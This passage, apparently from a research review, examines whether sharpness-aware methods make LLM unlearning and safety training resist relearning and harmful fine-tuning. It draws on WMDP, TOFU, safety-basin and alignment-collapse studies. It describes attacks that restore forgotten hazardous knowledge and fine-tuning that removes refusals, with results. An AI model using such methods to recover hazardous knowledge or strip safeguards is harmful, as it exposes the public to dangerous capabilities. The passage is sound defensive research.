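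PRISM keeps the probe fixed during unlearning. It adds a term to an NPO-style loss that trains the language model to produce activations on forget data that the probe classifies as harmless. It then applies SAM to the combined loss and adjusts the update where the forget and retain gradients conflict. This adjustment is meant to prevent the kind of collapse that Yan and colleagues observed with NPO and SAM.

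Yan and colleagues describe successful jailbreaks as moving the activations of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones, yet PRISM deliberately moves the activations of forget data in that direction. They argue that an attacker then has to move the activations a long way to bring back the undesired behaviour. But a model could satisfy a fixed probe by rearranging its activations while keeping the knowledge, so removing the knowledge still depends on the other part of the loss.

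Yan and colleagues report that PRISM outperformed earlier methods under several attacks on WMDP and MUSE, and balanced forgetting and usefulness better. PRISM combines a probe, SAM and conflict handling, so its overall results can't be credited to smoothness alone.

### Flattening one loss and sharpening the other

Work on image classifiers gives a reason to doubt that the forget loss should be flat at all. Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, studied an objective that combines the two losses in one sum,

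α × loss on retained images − (1 − α) × loss on forget images

where α sets the weight on retention. In their theoretical model, a small two-layer network sees images made of one informative patch and several patches of noise. Ordinary training can memorise the noise. Earlier theory had shown that SAM avoids this, because its perturbation pushes a neuron's response to the noise below zero. The neuron then switches off, and the noise no longer affects its weights.

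Tang and Khanna proved that this protection holds for the retained images but not for the forget images. The minus sign reverses the effect of the perturbation, so the neuron stays active and the network fits the noise in each forget image almost as much as it would under ordinary gradient descent. SAM still has an advantage because it can preserve accuracy with a smaller α, which leaves more weight for forgetting. Tang and Khanna bounded the difference in the required α at the order of √(d/n), where d is the model's dimension and n is the number of training images. In experiments on the image datasets CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, SAM improved several existing unlearning methods.

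Fitting the noise can help to erase particular images. Tang and Khanna therefore propose Sharp MinMax, which splits the model into two parts. It trains one on the retained data with SAM and the other on the forget data with sharpness maximisation, the opposite of what Fan and colleagues do. Sharp MinMax gave the best unlearning results in their experiments, especially for images the original model had strongly memorised.

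The two approaches serve different purposes. For a privacy request, the developer needs the model to behave as if it had never seen certain images, and overfitting to those images may be acceptable. Hazardous knowledge, however, is spread over many texts, and an attacker can fine-tune on texts that the developer never used. The theory behind Fan and colleagues' defence also predicts that a sharp forget loss makes relearning easier, because a small change to the weights can then undo much of the forgetting. A method's success at erasing samples is therefore not evidence that it resists relearning.

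### Erasing hallucinated objects

*Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (Fang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applies the defence to models that describe images. These models often mention objects that are not in the picture. An earlier unlearning method, EFUF, trains models not to produce such phrases, but a little further training on the phrases brings the errors back.

The method, SARE, uses three losses. The first makes phrases about absent objects less likely, the second preserves phrases about objects that are present, and the third preserves whole, reliable descriptions. SARE applies SAM's perturbation only to the first loss and computes the other two at the unperturbed weights. The first loss is the ordinary training loss with a minus sign, so the simulated attacker minimises the same loss as ordinary fine-tuning on the phrases about absent objects, without NPO's factor W.

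The table gives the percentage of descriptions that mention at least one absent object. The relearning samples come from the kind of data that produced the errors.

| Model and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | 60 samples | 100 samples | 140 samples | LoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, EFUF | 49.4 | 41.8 | 45.8 | 46.5 | 48.9 | 48.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, SARE | 49.4 | 34.4 | 34.6 | 35.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
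| mPLUG-Owl-7B, EFUF | 69.6 | 43.6 | 50.5 | 55.2 | 59.1 | 58.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl-7B, SARE | 69.6 | 37.3 | 42.3 | 44.9 | 45.8 | 47.2 |

Relearning on 140 samples undid 93% of EFUF's improvement on LLaVA and almost none of SARE's. On mPLUG-Owl, it undid 60% of EFUF's improvement and 26% of SARE's, so SARE's protection was far from complete on that model. LoRA fine-tuning damaged SARE more than relearning did, raising its error rate by 3.5 points on LLaVA and 9.9 on mPLUG-Owl.

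SARE also removed more errors than EFUF before relearning, by 7.4 points on LLaVA and 6.3 on mPLUG-Owl. This initial advantage and a flatter loss could both have contributed to its lead after relearning. Its descriptions became slightly less informative, with scores falling from 93.7 to 92.1 on LLaVA and from 91.1 to 89.6 on mPLUG-Owl.

On LLaVA, adversarial prompts raised SARE's error rate from 34.4% to 39.9% and EFUF's from 41.8% to 50.5%, which is slightly above the model's rate before unlearning. On mPLUG-Owl, they barely changed SARE's rate but raised EFUF's by 6.4 points. But on POPE, which asks directly whether an object is in the picture, SARE scored slightly below EFUF under adversarial prompts on both models, at 67.7 against 68.5 and 71.6 against 74.0.

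## Does sharpness-aware unlearning hold against heavier relearning?

The original biology tests of NPO with SAM used short attacks. The longest made three passes over 20 passages or one pass over 60, and SAM mainly delayed the recovery of the unlearned knowledge. Someone who has downloaded the weights can train for much longer. Fan and colleagues also scored the relearned models on the full set of biology questions, and the attacker's passages may have contained some of the answers. A correct answer after the attack could therefore come from knowledge that survived unlearning or from those passages.

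### Recovered or newly taught?

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, separate these two sources by randomly dividing a set of facts into two parts, T and V. They use facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. The developer unlearns both parts, the attacker fine-tunes the model on T only, and the evaluator tests it on V. Since training on T teaches the model nothing about V, accuracy well above guessing must come from information still in the weights. Retraining on T can bring back V because unlearning suppressed both parts in much the same way.

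As a check, Deeb and Roger trained a model on some invented birthdays and tested it on others it had never seen. Its accuracy reached at most 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

Their score is the recovery rate:

accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the questions can raise accuracy by itself. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods in the main tests, including RMU. These results are for models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on retained material.

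The split also allows a large attack, which could otherwise simply teach the answers. Deeb and Roger retrained on 628 questions for six epochs, tried six learning rates and kept the best result. They criticise the alternative, counting the steps or samples an attacker needs, because nobody knows what count would indicate real removal. Such a count also favours methods that only slow fine-tuning down. This criticism applies to both SAM and RepNoise. After an extensive search over learning rates and epochs, Deeb and Roger recovered as much accuracy from a RepNoise model as they got by fine-tuning the original.

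High accuracy on V shows that knowledge survived, but low accuracy does not prove that it is gone, because a method that hid each fact in a different part of the network might leave V hidden even after retraining on T. Facts learned in fine-tuning can also behave differently from facts learned in pretraining. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods. Benchmarks built on invented facts may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it would be for hazardous knowledge from pretraining.

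### A hundred epochs of relearning

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the split to test SAM on Llama-3.1-8B. They took 203 cybersecurity and 144 biology questions from WMDP, along with Deeb and Roger's set of dated events. For WMDP, the text to forget was three short sentences per question. T contained 80% of the facts and V the other 20%.

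The relearning attack ran for 100 epochs on the WMDP sets and 30 on the dates. Xiao and colleagues smoothed accuracy over windows of ten epochs (three for the dates) and reported the highest smoothed value. This assumes the attacker stops when accuracy peaks, so merely delaying recovery doesn't improve a defence's result if the knowledge returns before the run ends.

The table gives accuracy on V after relearning, measured as the average probability the model assigns to the correct option. Lower is better for the defender, and guessing gives about 25. Before unlearning, the model's accuracy was 57.6 on cybersecurity, 64.0 on biology and 68.4 on dates.

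| Unlearning method | Cyber | Cyber, with SAM | Biology | Biology, with SAM | Dates | Dates, with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 57.0 | 57.7 | 69.0 | 62.4 | 64.0 | 63.7 |
| NPO | 57.1 | 57.7 | 66.7 | 61.9 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| RMU | 54.6 | 53.5 | 49.8 | 49.0 | 64.3 | 65.6 |

On cybersecurity, NPO with SAM had lowered accuracy to 27.7, close to guessing, but the relearning attack restored all the lost accuracy. SAM helped most on biology, where it lowered NPO's accuracy after relearning by 4.8 points to 61.9, which is still 97% of the original model's accuracy. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate would instead compare the unlearned model with an original model that had also trained on T. This difference may matter, because two of the biology scores are higher than the original model's, which suggests that the retraining itself may have raised accuracy.

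The 4.8 points may also be partly chance. A fifth of the questions comes to only about 41 in cybersecurity and 29 in biology, so differences of a few points are weak evidence unless Xiao and colleagues averaged over several splits.

RMU gained almost nothing from SAM, and its gain was already small in the original tests. After relearning on 20 samples, Fan and colleagues measured an unlearning effectiveness of 0.39 for RMU and 0.42 for RMU with SAM, while SAM raised NPO's score by 0.13. They point out that RMU changes only three layers, whereas the attacker can train the whole model.

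Xiao and colleagues also tested MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of the network's feed-forward blocks away from their original values. On biology, adding SAM lowered accuracy after relearning from 58.8 to 48.5, a larger drop than any in the table. Their results for MLP Breaking with SAM on the other two datasets, cybersecurity and dates, are unusable because the two rows are identical in all five columns, including general knowledge and accuracy before the attack. Separate unlearning runs on different facts are very unlikely to give identical results, so at least one row is probably a copying error.

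### SAM with gradient filtering

SAM looks better in some combinations with CIR, a method that filters widely shared directions out of each unlearning update. The next table gives accuracy on V after the same attacks.

| Unlearning method | Dataset | Without SAM | With SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking and CIR | Cyber | 37.2 | 28.5 |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | Biology | 29.7 | 31.4 |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | Dates | 39.4 | 36.9 |
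| RMU and CIR | Cyber | 50.5 | 49.2 |
| RMU and CIR | Biology | 47.6 | 33.0 |
| RMU and CIR | Dates | 37.4 | 36.6 |

The cybersecurity result for MLP Breaking is the strongest evidence for SAM under long relearning. Accuracy was 28.5%, only a few points above guessing, while accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, stayed at about 65%. Minor-component unlearning, the method Xiao and colleagues propose, scored 31.6% when they added it to the same combination. Its scores ranged from 31.3% to 33.3% across five values of its main setting, so SAM beat it at every value.

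Xiao and colleagues describe SAM's improvements as limited and inconsistent, which is fair for the results as a whole but leaves out this gain of 8.7 points. The gain is also larger than the variation visible between their own runs, since MLP Breaking with CIR scored 38.9 in a separate comparison that stopped unlearning at a slightly different point. The experiment would still be worth repeating with other random seeds and splits, because the test set is small.

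RMU with CIR had an even larger gain on biology, 14.6 points, but MMLU fell from 63.7% to 57.2%, so some of the apparent resistance may be general damage. Xiao and colleagues decided when to stop unlearning by monitoring the loss on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. That loss had risen by 0.6% with SAM and by 1.0% without. A developer who monitored only this loss would have missed the drop in general knowledge.

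In the other four comparisons, SAM changed the result by less than 3 points, and one of those changes was for the worse. Neither combination gained much on more than one of the two WMDP datasets, so a developer could not assume that a gain on one kind of hazardous knowledge would carry over to another.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) offers a possible reason why SAM did so little by itself. Across 50 unlearning runs, Sondej and Yang found that forgetting achieved before the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1% survived a relearning attack, while relearning usually reversed later forgetting. In the experiments by Xiao and colleagues, NPO with SAM raised the WikiText loss by 10% on cybersecurity and 31% on biology. If the pattern carries over to WikiText loss, most of that forgetting was reversible despite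 SAM.

But disruption cannot fully explain the results. On cybersecurity, adding SAM to MLP Breaking and CIR made WikiText loss rise by 0.5% instead of 0.1%, and the model resisted relearning better.

### Agreement and disagreement in other tests

In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a result that at first looks worse for SAM. They used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictional authors, and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on 20 forget examples with LoRA, then measured how closely its answers to the remaining forget questions matched the correct ones. NPO with SAM scored 0.414 and NPO alone scored 0.348, so the SAM model revealed more of the material it was meant to forget. The difference was nearly the same when they fine-tuned all the weights.

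However, the SAM model had forgotten much less before the attack. It scored 0.762 on a combined measure of what the models still remembered, against 0.296 for NPO alone. It had also kept much more of its general usefulness. The experiment therefore compares mild unlearning with strong unlearning and provides little evidence about SAM's effect on relearning. TOFU also has several questions about each author, so the attack examples may not be fully independent of the test questions.

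*Crossing the Margin Cliff* nevertheless identifies a weakness in NPO. Once NPO's push on a token has faded, the retain loss can hold the token at a level from which relearning is easy. Yin and colleagues argue that SAM, which adds a perturbation to the same loss, does not fix this. Seven NPO variants designed for robustness, including the SAM one, averaged 0.41 after the attack, no better than plain NPO.

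In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025), relearning lowered forget quality from 0.52 to 0.37 for NPO, but only from 0.56 to 0.54 for NPO with SAM. SAM also did better than the paper's own method, ILU, which fell from 0.56 to 0.50. ILU trains the model so that fine-tuning on an unrelated task does not undo the unlearning. The paper attributes this lead to SAM's design, which assumes in advance what kind of attack is coming.

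Tang and Khanna also found a benefit in image classifiers, under a light attack. They retrained unlearned classifiers for one epoch on all the forget images, at small learning rates, and measured how much accuracy on those images rose. Adaptive SAM during unlearning made the rise smaller in 17 of 18 comparisons. The benefit varied by unlearning method. For an objective that reverses the training gradient, SAM reduced the rise by 0.1 points at the lowest learning rate and increased it by 0.2 at the highest, in one set of comparisons. For their own method, Sharp MinMax, SAM reduced the rise by between 3 and 6 points. Because the attack and the test used the same images, these results don't show whether the classifiers were slower to recover what they had unlearned or just slower to learn.

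### Why the results differ from the original ones

The amount of relearning is the most likely reason. In the biology tests, Fan and colleagues showed the model at most 60 passages, counting repeats. For cybersecurity, 80% of 203 questions with three sentences each is about 490 sentences, so 100 epochs would show the model nearly 49,000. That is a far larger attack, even though the sentences are short. SAM lost much of its advantage between 20 and 60 samples in the biology tests, and a delay of that size would disappear early in a 100-epoch run.

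The original experiments on news articles, where the relearning attacks used more samples than the biology ones, support the same conclusion. Before unlearning, the model scored 58.3 for reciting the removed articles word for word. Unlearning with NPO, with or without SAM, reduced the score to zero. Relearning raised it to 56.6 for NPO and 51.5 for NPO with SAM, so SAM prevented only a small part of the recovery.

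The data used in a relearning attack can matter as much as the attack's length. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) did not test SAM in *Distance Is Not Enough*, but they attacked several other unlearning methods on TOFU with retained data, forget data or both. For RMU on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a measure of how much removed text an attacker can extract rose from 0.054 to 0.123 with retained data, 0.139 with forget data and 0.755 with both. A defence that withstands one attack can therefore fail badly against another that uses much of the same data.

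Measuring recovery on held-out facts is a less convincing explanation. An attack that teaches none of the tested answers should, if anything, make a defence look stronger, yet the models recovered more fully under this protocol. SAM might have done better in the original tests because it slowed the learning of new answers, which a held-out test doesn't measure. But 60 passages could have taught the answers to only a small share of 1,273 questions, so this effect was probably minor.

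The models and forget data also differed. Fan and colleagues removed general biosecurity text from Zephyr-7B, whereas Xiao and colleagues removed short statements of particular facts from Llama-3.1-8B. These differences may affect how widely the unlearning spreads through the network, and therefore how easily training on some facts brings back others.

SAM is sensitive to its perturbation radius, and a poorly chosen one can remove its benefit or damage the model. Fan and colleagues settled on 0.01. On the *Harry Potter* task, the recitation score after relearning (lower is better) was 67.5 with plain NPO, 70.9 with a radius of 0.001, 58.4 with 0.01 and 53.0 with 0.1. The largest radius also lowered the score for retained knowledge from 34.7 to 23.9. Xiao and colleagues describe a search over seven values of their own method's main setting but no similar search for SAM, so their SAM baseline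 may be weaker than it could be.

Tuning SAM might not be enough, since even the best radius in the original tests mostly just delayed relearning. Plotting held-out accuracy after every epoch for NPO, with and without a well-tuned SAM, would resolve much of the uncertainty. If the two curves separated early and later met, attack length would be the main explanation. If they never separated, the model, the data or the held-out test would matter more.

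## Does measured sharpness predict which models resist?

If flatness makes safety training durable, a developer should be able to measure a model's sharpness before release to estimate how well its safeguards will survive fine-tuning. But there are several ways to measure sharpness, and they can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### Four measures that disagree

To measure sharpness, a developer could plot the loss while moving the weights in a random direction, find the curvature in the worst direction, compute the average curvature over all directions, or measure the length of the gradient. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows how these quantities are related for small changes to the weights. The average effect of random noise on the loss depends on the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, while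 the effect of the worst step from a minimum depends on the largest eigenvalue. Away from a minimum, the effect of the worst step depends mainly on the gradient's length, which does not affect the average under noise because uphill and downhill moves cancel.

In a large model, the worst step can raise the loss far more than an average step of the same length. Suppose the alignment loss of a model with 7 billion weights has a curvature of 1,000 in eight directions and zero in all the others. From the minimum, the worst step of length 0.1 raises the loss by ½ × 1,000 × 0.1², which is 5. A random step of the same length raises it by about 6 billionths on average. A random step would need a length of almost 3,000 to raise the loss by 5 on average. The gradient is zero at the minimum, so the same model would count as perfectly flat if sharpness were measured by gradient length.

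A second model has a curvature of 0.01 in each of a million directions. Its eigenvalues add up to 10,000, against 8,000 for the first model, so it is sharper on average. Yet a step of length 0.1 in its worst direction raises the loss by only 0.00005. Which model keeps its refusals longer depends on where fine-tuning moves the weights. An attacker follows a gradient, so a loss plot that looks smooth along random directions is weak evidence that a model will resist. The largest eigenvalue can also mislead, because fine-tuning lowers the loss on its own data and may not move the weights in the direction where the alignment loss rises fastest.

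### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, plotted safety instead of a loss. They added random noise to the weights of four open chat models: Llama2-7B-Chat, Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B. In each layer, the length of the noise was α times the length of the layer's weights. They then gave each model 80 harmful prompts from the AdvBench dataset and counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. In all four models, the attack success rate stayed near its original level while α was small, then rose abruptly. Peng and colleagues call the safe region a safety basin. The 13-billion-parameter Llama2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion-parameter version.

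At α = −0.25, Llama2 still solved an arithmetic problem correctly and complied fluently with a harmful request, so the jump does not simply mark the point where the model breaks down. At ±0.5 it produced disconnected words, which the scoring method also counts as successful attacks because they contain no refusal phrases.

The basin's flat floor may also result partly from the scoring method. Peng and colleagues had the models always choose the most likely token. If noise lowers the probability of starting a refusal from 0.99 to 0.6, the model still refuses every time, although the loss on that token has risen from 0.01 to 0.51. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, saw basins when they scored generated answers but smooth curves when they scored likelihoods. They argue that such thresholds do not fully explain the basins, because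 inside a basin the wording of an answer often changes while its conclusion stays correct. They also found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge, whereas Peng and colleagues saw only gradual changes on three MMLU subjects and concluded that basins were unique to safety.

### VISAGE

Peng and colleagues turned their plots into a score called VISAGE, short for "volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation":

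VISAGE = average of (100 − attack success rate at α), for α drawn evenly between −0.5 and 0.5

They average over three random directions and leave out every point where the attack success rate has reached 100%. They interpret a higher score as a sign that the model will be safer after fine-tuning, regardless of the fine-tuning data.

VISAGE leaves out the fully collapsed points, so it measures the basin's depth more than its width. Suppose one model refuses every harmful prompt up to α = 0.4 and another only up to α = 0.05, and both answer every prompt beyond those values. Read literally, the formula gives both models a score of 100. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and suggest width as a measure for future work.

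The score also depends on the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. Removing the prompt from an earlier version of Mistral lowered its score from 74.1 to 20.8. Llama3 scored 90.4 with Llama2's safety-focused prompt and 81.1 with none. VISAGE therefore measures a model and its prompt together, and anyone who has the weights can choose a different prompt.

### Two models behind the correlation

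Peng and colleagues computed VISAGE for all four models but reported fine-tuning results for only two, Llama2 and Vicuna. They trained both on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples and tested them on 520 AdvBench prompts. The last four columns give attack success rates in percent.

| Model | VISAGE | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 85.3 | 0.2 | 85.2 | 90.2 | 95.4 |
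| Vicuna-7B | 73.3 | 2.5 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 96.7 |

Llama2 had the higher score and resisted slightly better at every attack size. But with only two models, a measure unrelated to resistance would get the order right half the time, and the three attack sizes are not independent tests because they compare the same pair. Llama2 was also safer before fine-tuning, so the original attack success rate predicts the order just as well. The attacks broke both models, which never differed by more than 4 points afterward. Vicuna's score is also uncertain. Under the default prompt, one of the paper's tables lists it as 73.3 and another as 77.4, a discrepancy about a third as large as the gap between the two models' scores.

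Bach and colleagues use VISAGE to measure damage after fine-tuning, not to predict it. They average the score over 100 random directions and define alignment drift as how much it drops. The table lists the scores alongside the attack success rates from their experiment on choosing Dolly examples by gradient size.

| Fine-tuning examples | Qwen VISAGE | Qwen attack success (%) | Llama VISAGE | Llama attack success (%) |
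|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 2.1 | 67.7 | 3.2 |
| Closest to median gradient | 65.5 | 5.8 | 59.3 | 4.9 |
| Random | 57.0 | 12.7 | 52.8 | 9.8 |
| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4 | 48.9 | 15.1 |

Within each model, lower VISAGE goes with higher attack success. This is partly due to how VISAGE is defined, because it averages the attack success rate around the fine-tuned weights, and the attack success compared here is the rate at those same weights.

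The same results provide a small test of whether VISAGE predicts safety after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, Qwen did better than Llama on both measures, with a higher VISAGE score and a lower attack success rate. After fine-tuning on any of the three sets of examples, Qwen was less safe than Llama. The two VISAGE scores may not be comparable, because Bach and colleagues calibrated the range of α separately for each model. If they are comparable, VISAGE ranked this pair of models incorrectly and the other pair correctly.

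### Between the random and the worst direction

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that random directions miss the path of fine-tuning because they are nearly perpendicular to it. To show a model leaving its basin, they plotted safety along the straight line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones. This line can be drawn only after the model has been fine-tuned.

Chen and colleagues compared steps of equal length along random, worst and fine-tuning directions. Along the worst direction, all three models had lost every measured ability at the smallest step plotted, so their curves coincided. This measure therefore cannot rank the models, at least at that scale.

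The fine-tuning directions came from Qwen2.5-7B. The direction from this model to its official long-context version looked much like a random one, with a wide safe region. One epoch on Alpaca gave a narrower and steeper curve. Ten steps on AdvBench gave a direction along which safety collapsed quickly, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up about as well as under random noise. A plot of the original Qwen model along a single random direction could not have distinguished these three cases. The narrow safety basin in *AsFT* also depends on direction.

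Random noise does support a mathematical guarantee. Let p be the model's average safety score when every weight receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let d be the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights. Chen and colleagues apply a known result to show that the fine-tuned model, under the same noise, has an average score of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The bound holds for any fine-tuning, including an attack. It works because averaging over noise limits how quickly the score can change with the weights.

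For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues show that p is at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003. With those values, the guarantee falls to 0.5 once the weights move 0.0038. In full fine-tuning, the first AdamW step alone can move them roughly 0.8, about 200 times as far. Covering that step would require a basin with σ around 0.6, but the largest σ at which they report testing Qwen's basin is 0.01. Chen and colleagues call the guarantee loose, and it is too weak to cover practical fine-tuning.

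A model's robustness to noise may still help predict how it responds to milder fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 models with 127 million parameters using ordinary optimisation, SAM, a form of dropout, or Gaussian noise on the weights, then fine-tuned them on Alpaca. Models that lost less performance under noise also lost less during fine-tuning, and pretraining with noise worked best. This result is more relevant to prediction than the guarantee, but it comes from a handful of small models and concerns general ability rather than refusals.

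### When curvature steers the model

A measurement at the starting weights could also fail because fine-tuning changes direction as it goes. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer and colleagues describe how training that begins in a harmless direction can bend towards a sensitive one. Their argument rests on three conditions:

1. The alignment loss is steep in a few directions, the leading eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix F, and almost flat in the rest.
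2. At the start, the gradient g of the customer's loss has almost no component in those sensitive directions.
3. As the weights move along the gradient, it turns towards the sensitive directions. Formally, if H is the Hessian of the customer's loss, the part of Hg that lies in the sensitive directions has a length of at least γ, after weighting by the square root of F.

For a short training time t, the weights move by

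−t g + (t²/2) Hg + smaller terms

The first term contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions because of the second condition, so the remaining movement there grows as t². The alignment loss rises with the square of that movement, so the damage grows as t⁴, and doubling the training increases it sixteenfold.

An invented example with two weights shows the effect. The alignment loss is 50x², so only x is sensitive, and the customer's loss is −y − 0.1xy. At (0, 0) the customer's gradient is (0, −1), so training begins by increasing y alone. Once y is positive, increasing x also lowers the customer's loss, so training increases x too. After one unit of training time, x is about 0.05 and the alignment loss is 0.125. After two units, x is about 0.2 and the alignment loss is 2. Doubling the training time therefore makes the alignment loss about 16 times as large, whereas a steady push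 along x from the beginning would have made it only four times as large.

The theorem concerns gradient flow, an idealised version of training with infinitely small steps and no noise, momentum or rescaling of gradients. It assumes smooth losses and covers only the early part of training. Springer and colleagues show that a weaker local condition can replace their assumption of an exact fit to the alignment data. The sensitive directions may rotate as the weights move, which can subtract a term of order t² that the push from curvature has to outweigh.

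The step to t⁴ also has a gap. The proof subtracts an error term that can be as large as a multiple of t³, which exceeds t⁴ for small t. In the two-weight example the error is zero because the alignment loss is exactly quadratic. In a neural network the error may not be zero, so the proof as written does not guarantee fourth-power growth. In addition, any small initial component in the sensitive directions grows in proportion to t and can dominate at first. The bending mechanism remains plausible, but the exact power is less certain than the term "scaling law" suggests.

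### What the alignment-collapse experiments measured

The experiments in the same paper do not estimate γ or track damage over training time, so they do not test whether damage grows as the fourth power of time. Springer and colleagues say the necessary second-order calculation takes too much compute. That is true of the full Hessian, but the third condition needs only the product Hg, which two gradient computations can approximate, as in SAM.

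Springer and colleagues test the first condition. They computed gradients on 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, compressed the gradients for each weight matrix to 4,096 dimensions with a random projection, and found that a few eigenvalues of the resulting matrix dominated. Some of this concentration was unavoidable. If each answer gives one gradient, the resulting matrix has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096 for any model.

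Their other experiment comes closer to prediction. For each fine-tuned model they calculated an overlap score,

ΔWᵀ F ΔW

where ΔW is the compressed weight change from fine-tuning and F is the compressed Fisher matrix of the original model. Apart from a factor of one half, this is the quadratic estimate of how much the alignment loss has risen. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, and a language model judged the answers to 520 harmful prompts on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

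With full fine-tuning, the overlap score mostly separated dangerous datasets from safe ones. Bad medical advice and risky financial advice scored about the same as openly harmful data, while dialogue summaries and school mathematics scored lower. The main exception was a set of 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had selected for their harmful effect. Its overlap was similar to that of the safe datasets, yet it raised harmfulness to about 3.7 in both models. With LoRA, the overlap score showed no clear relation to harm.

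Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk before deployment, and it needs no harmful test prompts. But computing it requires the finished weight change, so a developer cannot use it to forecast how a model will respond to an unknown attacker. It also compares datasets for a given model, not models under a given attack. The score grows with the square of the update's length, so it may succeed partly because larger updates do more damage. Comparing it with the length of ΔW alone would show how much the curvature adds.

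The results also seem to conflict with the paper's claim that degradation is unavoidable. Llama's harmfulness was 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or school mathematics. The three conditions may not have held in those runs, but nobody could have known that in advance without an estimate of γ.

### Same model, different sharpness

Raw sharpness is also an unreliable predictor because rescaling the weights can change it without changing the model's output. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) illustrates this with a network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, so only the product ab affects the output. If the loss is ½(ab − 1)², every pair with ab = 1 fits perfectly, and the largest curvature at such a point is a² + b². This is 2 at a = b = 1 and about 100 at a = 0.1 and b = 10.

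Scale-adjusted sharpness, the measure behind adaptive SAM, removes the difference. It amounts to multiplying each entry of the Hessian by the sizes of the two weights involved, which makes the largest adjusted curvature in the example 2 at both points. Peng and colleagues scale their noise to each layer, which similarly protects VISAGE against the rescaling of whole layers. Springer and colleagues' overlap score is also unaffected if a rescaling changes ΔW and F together.

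Adjusting for the size of each weight does not account for every way a transformer's weights can change without affecting its output. Attention layers compare tokens using the product of two matrices, the queries and the keys. Multiplying one by any invertible matrix and the other by the matching inverse leaves the product unchanged. This can mix weights together as well as rescale them, and the adjustment handles only the rescaling. Da Silva and colleagues therefore treat all equivalent settings of the weights as one point and measure distances between these points. Their measure correlated more strongly with generalisation in image and language transformers than earlier measures had, although generalising to new data is not the same as resisting fine-tuning.

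A model's confidence can also distort measured sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that once a classifier gets all its training data right, scaling up its outputs keeps reducing even the adjusted sharpness without changing any predictions. They correct for this by normalising the outputs. The empirical Fisher has a similar weakness when a model becomes more certain of its refusals.

An attacker's optimiser, however, does depend on scale. In the two-weight network, plain gradient descent is stable near a = b = 1 at any learning rate below 1, but near a = 0.1 and b = 10 the limit is about 0.02. A fixed attack with a learning rate of 0.1 could therefore fail against the rescaled model, even though that model computes the same function. An attacker who lowers the learning rate or undoes the rescaling would avoid this failure. Raw sharpness may predict the result of one fixed training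 recipe, but a scale-adjusted measure is more relevant to attackers who adapt.

### A test of prediction

Research on generalisation offers a design for testing whether sharpness predicts resistance, and a reason for caution about expecting it to. Andriushchenko and colleagues took 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet with different settings and compared their ranking by sharpness with their ranking by test error. The rank correlation, which is +1 if the two orders match and −1 if one reverses the other, was close to zero or negative for scale-adjusted sharpness. Across their experiments, sharpness tracked training settings such as the learning rate better than it tracked performance. They compared only models with the same architecture and training set, and measured sharpness on the same examples, because changing any of these changes the loss surface.

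A test for safety would need many aligned versions of one base model, made with different refusal data, optimisers and random seeds. With only two models, a rank correlation can only be +1 or −1, and even five would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in 120. A larger set would also allow comparisons within each alignment method. Pooling methods could hide a real relationship or create a false one. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that flatter image classifiers tended to have a smaller generalisation gap when trained without regularisation, but not when trained with data augmentation and SAM.

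Researchers would have to measure sharpness before any attack, on harmful prompts that the alignment stage had not used. They could measure it along random directions, the worst direction and the direction of a brief trial attack, each with and without scale adjustment. The models should also start out equally safe, matched on refusal probability as well as attack success rate, because models with the same success rate can have very different refusal probabilities. Matching both would show whether sharpness adds any information beyond a simpler measurement.

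Models need to be tested at several attack strengths because a weak attack may break none of them and a strong one may break them all. In *TamperBench*, strong attacks broke all 21 models. Hossain and colleagues also report an average over malicious attacks, which reflects how hard an attacker would have to search for one that works, so models can differ more on it. The choice of harm measure could also affect the ranking, since increases in their main harmfulness score correlated at only 0.54 to 0.71 with increases on three other safety benchmarks.

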